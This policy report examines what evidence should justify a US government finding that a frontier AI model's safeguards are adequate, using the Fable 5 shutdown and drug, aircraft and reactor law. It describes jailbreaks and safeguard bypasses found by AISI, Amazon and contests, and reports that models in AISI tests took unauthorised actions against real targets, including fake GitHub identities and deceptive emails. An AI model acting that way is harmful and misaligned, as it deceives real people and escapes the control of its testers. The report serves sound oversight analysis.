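# What Evidence Should Justify a Government Finding That an AI Model's Safeguards Are Adequate

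## What it means for a government to find safeguards adequate

In administrative law, a finding is an official's formal conclusion that the evidence meets a standard set in advance. Officials must make one before they approve a medicine or an aircraft. In 2026 the United States government began, in practice, to approve the release of some AI models. To make a finding for a model that could help with a serious cyberattack or a biological weapon, an official would have to conclude that its safeguards are good enough for people to use it despite that risk.

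### Models with dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability model is an AI model that, without safeguards, could materially help someone cause mass harm or could cause it by its own actions. OpenAI released one, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

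Two weeks later the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a test of the model's capabilities on Zero Energy, a practice network modelled on a company's, with a professionally reviewed security design and no deliberately planted way in. The model had to find a route and exploit it without human help. It succeeded in all 12 runs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. But the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect public deployment. The test therefore shows what the safeguards have to hold back but does not measure how well they do so.

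Models have also done harm through their own actions. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. AISI had given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards. It traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, but its researchers still could not fully explain why the models had turned from the test environment to real targets.

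### The layers of safeguards

A safeguard is any measure that keeps a dangerous capability from being used. Developers use several safeguards together in layers, an approach OpenAI calls "defense in depth" in *Managing frontier AI risk*, its November 2026 account of its own practice.

The first safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on examples until it declines harmful requests. A user can still get past a model's safeguards with a prompt called a jailbreak, such as a convincing story about why the request is legitimate.

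Classifiers are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those they flag as dangerous. They work like an airport baggage scanner, which checks every bag regardless of what its owner told the check-in clerk.

Account checks let the developer reserve the riskiest functions for people who have verified their identity. American pharmacists similarly ask for identification before selling certain cold medicines, because criminals can turn the ingredients into methamphetamine. OpenAI lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards in the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research.

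Monitoring covers a longer period. A developer can catch a user who splits a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces, just as a bank may freeze a card after a run of odd payments that would not have looked suspicious individually.

Every other layer of safeguards depends on protecting the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Someone who steals them can run the model on their own computers without classifiers, account checks or monitoring, and can retrain it to remove its refusals. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, after which a determined user can remove any safeguard.

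Adequacy is harder to judge when safeguards are layered. A classifier may still block a jailbreak that defeats refusal training, so one broken layer does not prove that the whole system fails. An official therefore has to judge the product as people will use it. If the developer later switches off a classifier for some customers, those customers have a different system from the one the evidence covers.

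### What sets a finding apart

Before a new theatre opens, an engineer measures the water pressure at the sprinklers, which gives a test result. The owner may invite the fire chief to walk round and comment, which is a voluntary review. The fire marshal then makes a finding by signing a statement that the building meets the fire code. Based on that finding, the city issues a permit, which is the licence the theatre legally needs to open. The owner still decides whether to open on Friday.

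AI policymakers in 2026 had plenty of test results, such as the 12 runs on Zero Energy. A result describes what happened under stated conditions but doesn't include a standard for judging it, so somebody still has to decide whether it is good enough.

The US AI Safety Institute, set up at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) after a 2023 executive order, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements provided no public transparency about the testing and left out other leading developers. According to the consultancy EY, the government announced similar agreements with several leading developers on 5 May 2026 through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department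 office that tests frontier models. Reviewers may learn a great deal under such agreements, but they don't have to reach a conclusion, and the developer remains free to release the model.

A company's own release decision can be strict. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, testified that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" on two occasions (quoted in Not For Private Gain, 2026). The campaign notes that the public lacks details of when and why. But such a committee applies the company's standard and answers to the company.

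A government finding that safeguards are adequate requires a standard that the developer did not choose, evidence that others can examine later, and a certifying official who signs the conclusion and answers for it. If the evidence falls short, the official must refuse the authorisation, and a court may later review whether the evidence supported the finding.

### The questions a finding must answer

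A finding that safeguards are "adequate" means little unless the government specifies which attackers they must stop and which users will have access. Safeguards that stop a bored teenager may not slow down a criminal gang, let alone a foreign intelligence service. Giving access to a hospital's security team, which the developer has vetted and can phone, poses a different risk from giving it to anyone with a credit card.

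The official must also state how confident they are that the safeguards will hold, since a more patient attacker may succeed where testers failed. They must state who checked the safeguards, because the developer's staff know the system best but have the most to gain from approval, while outsiders have less to gain but know the system less well. Finally, they must state how long the finding stands, because models and attack methods change quickly. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in late June 2026 and was selling GPT-6.2 by mid-November. A finding with no end date will eventually describe a system or a threat that no longer exists.

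Writers on AI policy usually look to the regulation of drugs, aircraft types and nuclear reactors, because in all three a US official must judge safety before the public bears the risk, largely on evidence from the company seeking approval. The agencies also have decades of experience, some of it bad, with setting conditions on approvals, carrying out inspections and withdrawing approvals.

### How the United States came to approve releases

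On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would designate a model above a set threshold on the benchmark a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and help it choose "trusted partners" for early use, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days of access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026); the White House postponed the signing after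 industry complained of overregulation.

Trump also explicitly ruled out a licence. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Trump's order does not direct any official to find that a model's safeguards are adequate. Its benchmark measures how capable a model is, and only in cyber, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not meet the definition. The 30-day period is also narrower than most summaries suggest, because it runs before the developer's planned release to trusted partners, which may come well before a public launch. The Congressional Research Service saw further gaps if major developers declined to take part or if the review was too short to identify the risks. Lawyers at Skadden nevertheless expected that the framework "could provide a foundation for more substantial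 federal oversight" (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026).

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models out of public access. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, but only as a limited preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it was doing so "at their request". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

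Whether this amounts to licensing is disputed. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that it does, because OpenAI could hardly refuse a request after what had happened to Anthropic. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, also spoke of a "de facto licensing regime", in remarks that Nolan quotes. In the government's favour, the order disclaims licensing, OpenAI agreed to the request, and clearance came 12 days after the preview, a short delay for letting a few defenders go first. The sequence of events makes the critics' account of the pressure plausible, but they infer the threat from the timing and cite no direct evidence of one. They also accept that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

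Officials cleared GPT-5.6 in July, more than three weeks before the framework's 1 August deadline, so they did not rely on the finished framework. OpenAI's competitors could not have learned from the clearance what they would have to show.

The White House finished its framework by the deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen them, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On 4 August officials discussed it with the leading companies, which agreed to it. The available details come from people familiar with the process. By Nolan's account, the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national-security risk. Neither term is clearly defined. Developers submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, and a mix of officials, rather than a single agency, reviews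 it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limits on use by the developer's own employees. Models with published weights appear to fall outside the framework, although those are the ones whose safeguards users can remove.

If these accounts are right, the review could produce useful evidence. But when a review is shared and its terms are undefined, it is hard to tell who concluded that a model was safe enough, or what test it passed.

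### Where matters stood in December 2026

Companies made more promises in the autumn, but the government set no legal standard. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had access to it. On 29 September, Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed a White House accord on what the administration now calls "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies accepted four layers of control: internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating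 ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

An outside audit could supply some of the evidence a finding needs, but the auditor's reports go to the company's board, and no official has to read them or sign anything. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objected to accepting high-stakes AI on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Bills in Congress, including the FRONTIER Act, would establish oversight in law.

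OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying ChatGPT users and developers on the same day, 17 November, as Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. GPT-5.6, by contrast, had been released in stages. Executive Order 14409 does not require anyone to announce a review or its outcome, so outsiders could not tell from the launch whether officials had examined GPT-6.2 Astra or what they had concluded.

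The European Union's AI Act lets developers release a general-purpose model, the kind that can perform many different tasks, without prior approval, but it requires developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce serious risks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's article that month, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. If the Commission judges a model's safeguards inadequate, it can therefore impose penalties under the Act, though quite possibly after millions of people have begun to use the model.

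## The Fable 5 case: access withdrawn and approved within three weeks

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US Commerce Department directive led the company to switch it off for every user. The model came back on 1 July with a new classifier. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the directive as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

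### What the launch tests found

Anthropic launched two versions of the same model. It gave Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for organisations that defend critical software. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers to detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

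The classifiers restricted access to strong hacking capabilities. In one test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, without the browser's usual outer defences in place. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%), compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anyone who fully bypassed Fable's safeguards would therefore gain far more capability than the older Opus 4.8 could offer.

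Fable 5's safeguards were hard to get past. Anthropic's automated attacker, which could rewind and retry over as many as 400 turns, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its default safeguards. A public contest drew about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. Contestants found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, but no universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful tasks. However, they were attacking Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, and they could not automate their attacks through the developer interface or rewind after a block. A smaller private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

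The UK's AISI got further, finding a jailbreak within a few hours that produced answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a complete long one. AISI called these results interim and warned against using them to rank Fable's safeguards against others. AISI was still testing when Anthropic launched the model, and Anthropic acknowledged in the launch post that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

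Anthropic had said that it expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, so AISI's result was uncomfortably close to the limit. The tests showed that the safeguards were much stronger than those on earlier models, but that a skilled team could partly defeat them in less than a week. Nobody had set a standard for deciding whether that was good enough for the public. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and that the government had not objected.

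### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the result on 11 June on a call with White House officials arranged to discuss something else. They urged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios. It was unclear whether Amazon had run its tests at the White House's request, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security and that it keeps such talks private.

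The two sides describe the next day differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the company learned in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and received no further detail.

The directive from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relies on a copy seen by Bloomberg News. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality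 in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that he relied partly on a rule covering exports that pose an "unacceptable risk" of reaching the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm considers it novel to treat remote use of a model as an export, and a customer of Anthropic has sued, arguing that the directive exceeds the government's powers. An official applying the rule considers where a product might end up and, unlike one making a safeguards finding, never has to say how strong its safeguards should be.

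### The government's case

Officials had good reason to fear Mythos, the model behind Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had kept it from the public since April because of its hacking ability. KIRO 7 reported that US intelligence agencies had also tested Mythos on classified systems, and that an official confirmed it identified vulnerabilities within hours. The official cautioned that finding flaws within hours does not mean exploiting them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim at a hearing on 11 June, saying that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems".

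Only days after launch, Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Officials concluded that if American researchers could do this, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop. The bypass might have been minor, but nobody could be sure how far a foreign intelligence service would extend it. Keeping Fable online during the investigation would have exposed the public to that risk, whereas a pause would mainly have hurt Anthropic and its customers.

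The administration says it asked for such a pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. By his account, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, the government then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the problem. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". Officials had also told Anthropic that Fable would be the first test of the 2 June executive order, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic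 told Fox that the company never refused to fix anything and that the first call included no details. Neither side has published a record of the calls.

*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials acted partly because they also suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. The White House says it first threatened export controls over the same issue a couple of weeks earlier, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, add that Anthropic had expanded an approved list of 111 outside organisations by about 50. The additions included a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of Chinese ties. The NSA was already pressing for emergency controls before Fable launched.

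Anthropic says the White House never mentioned Chinese access in the June talks, and a source close to the company says it quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. But the China account explains why the directive covered Mythos 5, and the jailbreak cannot. Anthropic had already removed the cyber safeguards for Mythos 5 users, so they had no need to bypass them.

It may also reconcile the conflicting accounts of warnings. The White House describes an earlier threat over who could use Mythos. Anthropic's side complains that nobody warned it that Fable was a national security threat. Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic would not have learned from a warning about Mythos's users that Fable's classifiers were too weak.

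In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the decision before a House committee. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing office. S&P Global (2026) reported that he also confirmed there had been no interagency review and said the law required none. The department has not published the evaluation. Officials may have studied the underlying model for weeks, but only about a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the directive, which left little time to test the bypass itself.

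### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic answered the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that thousands of hours of red-teaming by the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic staff found no universal jailbreak. The company said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that recalling models on such grounds "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

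Anthropic later compared Fable 5's results with what other models could do. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had gotten the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic lists, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

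Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and agreed. She writes in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had used code containing known or deliberately planted flaws and that the model had done ordinary defensive work. Moussouris sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, so she is harder to dismiss as a partisan of Anthropic, although Anthropic gave her the report. She believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. Nearly 80 security professionals signed an open letter asking for the controls to be lifted, but by her account they had not seen the report, so their letter adds little evidence about the bypass.

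Fox Business gives a far more alarming account, saying the workaround unlocked the "full cyber abilities" of the more advanced model. No public evidence supports that claim. If a small model can produce the same output, the output gave an attacker almost nothing beyond what existing tools already offered.

The comparison covers only what the researchers got out of Fable, but officials also worried about what others might get with the same technique. Anthropic says the technique reached only its "safety margin", meaning probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. To check that, an outsider would need the report and results from trying the technique on dangerous tasks, and neither is public.

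AISI's findings were arguably more worrying than Amazon's report, since AISI's testers had got the model to take several steps of a malicious task. Those findings had been public since launch day, but officials defending the directive talked about Amazon's report instead.

### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks were deadlocked. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the directive, the evidence threshold he had applied and his criteria for lifting the directive. Their questions, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), nearly list what a written finding would contain. They requested a reply by 26 June.

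On that date Lutnick let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version without cyber safeguards came back first. That order makes sense only if officials were relying on who the users were.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic, working with the government, had trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI's own report is not public,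 so the only source for that verdict is Anthropic, the company under review.

For future models, Anthropic also committed to giving government testers early access to the models and their safeguards, notifying officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, supplying staff and computing power for joint research, and working towards a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

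The new classifier blocked some harmless requests. Fable had been strict from the start. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that on the day after launch, the question "What is protein?" was enough to switch a user to the weaker model. Still, in early data, more than 95% of sessions had no such switch. Anthropic said the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often. Within days of the relaunch, users were complaining of tighter limits on coding and of blocked basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The change also affected defenders, who find and fix flaws using the same kinds of request that the classifier is now more likely to flag.

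### What the approval left unexplained

Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. He did not say what standard the model had met. An administration official had told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the government. That is a capability threshold for review, and developers cannot tell from it how good their safeguards must be to pass.

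The 99% figure is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the reported problem but weak evidence that the safeguards will stop the next one, so it can't serve as the missing standard. It applies to one technique, and Anthropic had trained the classifier to stop the behaviour that technique produced, so a high score was to be expected. An attacker can also try more than once. Anthropic did not publish how many attempts it made, how much it varied them or how often the old safeguards had blocked the same technique.

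It is also unclear why the evidence was enough on 30 June but not on 12 June. The simplest explanation, which fits Sacks's account, is that the government demanded a patch and got one. Officials also had 18 days to test the safeguards themselves. But if Anthropic reports CAISI's view correctly, the government's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards too, which were on the model when Lutnick stopped it.

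Renewed trust in Anthropic may have mattered as much as the classifier in the government's decision to withdraw the controls. *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report published by the Jerusalem Post, quotes Lutnick's letter withdrawing them. The quoted passage lists Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards and releases, and report malicious activity, but it includes no test results.

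Anthropic later loosened the restrictions on a related task. In the system card for a successor, Fable 5.1, it wrote that users would be able to use the model to search source code for vulnerabilities. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June.

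## The legal standard: what drug, aircraft and reactor officials must find

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that his department had approved Fable 5, he named no test that the model had met. Officials who approve drugs, aircraft and reactors must apply tests that Congress wrote into law. Drug reviewers weigh benefit against harm, aircraft engineers check a design against published rules, and reactor regulators must secure a minimum level of protection whatever it costs.

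### Drugs: benefit against risk

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must refuse to approve a new drug unless the applicant offers "substantial evidence" that it works. Section 355(d) of title 21 of the US Code defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its maker claims. In a controlled investigation, researchers typically compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not. Courts use the phrase "substantial evidence" for a much weaker test when they review an agency's factual conclusions, where it means little more than a "mere scintilla" of evidence. An AI law that uses the phrase would need to specify which meaning applies.

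The FDA long took the plural "investigations" to mean at least two trials. By convention, a trial has at most a 2.5% chance, or 1 in 40, of making a useless drug look effective. If two trials are independent, the chance that both do so is at most 1 in 1,600. In 1997 Congress let the agency accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence. *Clinical Trial Evidence Supporting FDA Approval of Novel Therapeutic Agents, 2005–2012* (Downing et al., 2014) found that more than a third of the uses approved in those years rested on a single pivotal trial. In February 2026 two senior FDA officials, Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial with confirmatory evidence would become the norm, and the agency made this change without a new vote in Congress.

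To show that a drug is safe, the applicant must have run "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable". This requirement rises as science advances, because an application that omits a better toxicity test may fall short as soon as that test becomes practical. The FDA's wording would suit AI safeguards well. Under it, a developer that ran a public jailbreak contest would also have to run automated attacks, as Anthropic did for Fable 5.

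No drug is perfectly safe, so the FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits. In *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), the Supreme Court explained that a drug is unsafe if its potential for death or injury "is not offset by the possibility of therapeutic benefit". Reviewers will accept chemotherapy that makes a cancer patient violently ill, but they would reject the same compound as a headache pill. The comparison is manageable because the label specifies the disease, the dose and the patients.

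### Aircraft: compliance with published rules

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft type, meaning the design that every aircraft of that model shares. Under section 44704 of title 49, it "shall issue" the certificate once it finds that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the regulations and minimum standards. The word "shall" removes the official's discretion, so the FAA cannot reject a compliant airliner on the grounds that airlines already have enough. It also cannot excuse a weak wing on the grounds that the aircraft would be cheap to fly.

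Under 14 CFR 21.21, the FAA can approve an aircraft that misses a requirement if other features provide "an equivalent level of safety". The FAA must also find that "no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe" for its category, so it can reject an aircraft that meets every rule but has a danger nobody foresaw when writing them.

When an aircraft has a "novel or unusual design feature" that existing rules do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra requirements for that one design. In 2007 it wrote them for the large lithium-ion batteries on Boeing's 787, requiring Boeing to prevent a battery from overheating uncontrollably. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that a short circuit inside one cell would not spread to its neighbours, and the FAA certified the aircraft. In January 2013 a battery on a parked 787 in Boston caught fire after a short circuit in one cell spread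 to others. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed both Boeing's design and the FAA's failure to spot the weakness during certification. The FAA had identified the right hazard and written a sensible rule, but it accepted poor evidence that Boeing had met the rule.

Special conditions can also take years. Joby Aviation applied in 2018 to certify an electric air taxi, a kind of aircraft that had no complete set of rules. The FAA published the final criteria for its design in 2024. By comparison, OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 in less than five months.

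### Reactors: a floor of protection

The Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to find that a reactor will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The NRC's long-standing rule on operating licences, 10 CFR 50.57, requires "reasonable assurance" that the plant can run without endangering the public and that the operator will follow the regulations.

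Congress defined neither "adequate protection" nor "reasonable assurance". Courts have accepted that adequate protection allows some risk and that reasonable assurance requires less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. In 2009, when opponents of renewing the Oyster Creek plant's licence argued for 95% confidence, the NRC refused to equate reasonable assurance with any percentage. It relied on technical judgement and compliance with its rules. In practice, the NRC presumes that a plant that meets its rules is safe enough. The NRC adopted numerical safety goals in 1986, but they guide its staff and do not define the legal standard.

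In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court struck down the NRC's rule on "backfits", the changes it orders at existing plants, because the rule seemed to let the agency consider cost in every case. The court held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, or when it enforces that level. The NRC may order improvements beyond that level and weigh their cost. The commission rewrote its rule to match, and the court upheld the new version in 1989.

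Regulators can raise the minimum level of safety without any change in the wording of the legal standard. In March 2012, a year after the meltdowns at Fukushima, the NRC ordered American reactors to prepare for losing all electrical power after a natural disaster. It classed the measures as necessary for adequate protection, so the owners could not object that they were too expensive. This flexibility helps regulators respond to new threats, but it will alarm companies trying to plan ahead.

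### Who has to prove what

In all three systems, the company bears the burden of proof. The FDA must refuse a drug if tests show that it is unsafe or "do not show" that it is safe. An aircraft maker must demonstrate compliance with each requirement. In a contested reactor hearing, the applicant must persuade the licensing board that its case is more likely right than wrong. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the applicant has not met its burden, and the product stays off the market.

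Lawmakers have to decide how sure an official must be and what the official must be sure of, two kinds of strictness that are easy to confuse. An official might be 55% sure that a model's safeguards will stop 999 attackers in 1,000, or 99% sure that they will stop half. A law that requires officials to be "highly confident" that safeguards are "reasonable" could be weaker than one that requires them to think it more likely than not that the safeguards will defeat a foreign intelligence service.

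Developers can fairly object to this burden, because nobody can prove that a model has no jailbreaks, just as nobody can prove that an aircraft has no hidden flaws. If the law demanded such proof, every model would fail. Anthropic made a version of this argument against the June directive. Regulators of drugs, aircraft and reactors avoid this problem by specifying what evidence is sufficient. For example, an aircraft maker has to show that a wing withstands one and a half times the greatest load expected in service.

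The alternative is to let developers release models unless the government can show they are dangerous. That protects companies from arbitrary officials, and it suits products whose harms are small or easy to reverse. It suits models with dangerous capabilities less well, because the developer has the model and the test logs and employs most of the experts. If the evidence is thin, the decision should go against the developer, because it could have produced more.

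### How sure is sure enough?

The two possible mistakes do different amounts of harm, and these amounts determine how sure an official should be. Let *p* be the probability, on all the evidence, that the safeguards are adequate. Let *C_a* be the harm from approving a model whose safeguards are inadequate, and *C_r* the harm from refusing one whose safeguards are adequate.

Approval is a mistake only if the safeguards are inadequate, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C_a*. Refusal is a mistake only if they are adequate, so its expected cost is *p* × *C_r*. The official should approve when approval has the lower expected cost:

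(1 − *p*) × *C_a* < *p* × *C_r*

Rearranging this gives the decision rule:

*p* > *C_a* / (*C_a* + *C_r*)

If a wrong approval and a wrong refusal do equal harm, the official needs to be just over 50% sure before approving. If a wrong approval does nine times as much harm, they need to be over 90% sure.

Suppose a model has strong hacking skills and, if its safeguards are inadequate, there is a 5% chance that someone will use it for an attack costing $40 billion before a successor replaces it. *C_a* is then 5% of $40 billion, or $2 billion. Suppose also that refusing an adequate model would delay it by two months and cost its users $200 million. The threshold is $2 billion / $2.2 billion, or about 91%. An official who is 85% sure that the safeguards are adequate should refuse, because the expected cost is $300 million for approval and $170 million for refusal.

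If the developer instead asks to release the model only to vetted defenders, misuse becomes much less likely, so *C_a* falls to $200 million. Refusing these users would cost $100 million. The threshold therefore drops to 67%, and the same official, still 85% sure, should approve. This may be why trusted partners got Mythos 5 back before the public got Fable 5.

The decision can depend on the chance of an attack, which nobody can measure well. If that chance were 1% in the example instead of 5%, *C_a* would be $400 million, the threshold for public release would fall to 67%, and the official should approve instead of refusing. Writing the estimate down still helps, because other people can then challenge it.

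Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) applied similar reasoning to real diseases in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* They used data on the burden of each disease to estimate the harm from approving a useless drug and from rejecting a useful one. They then calculated which false-positive rate (the chance that a useless drug is approved) would minimise the total expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, they put the best rate at between 23.9% and 27.8%, so the FDA's conventional 2.5% was much too strict. For prostate cancer, which patients survive far more often, the best rate was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the convention was somewhat too lax.

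These results are evidence against requiring the same confidence level for all AI models and users. But the method is harder to apply to AI. Isakov and his co-authors had public health statistics, and the harm from a bad drug falls mostly on the people who take it. Nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted attacks, and a single biological attack could kill people who never used the model. If a wrong approval did 1,000 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, an official would have to be 99.9% sure that the safeguards were adequate before approving the model. Critics of pre-release approval can reasonably object that this rule amounts to a ban.

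Part of the answer is to count only the harm that refusing approval would prevent. If attackers can already get the same help from another model, approving this one adds little danger. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other models to make this point. *C_a* should therefore reflect uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do with the model than with tools already available.

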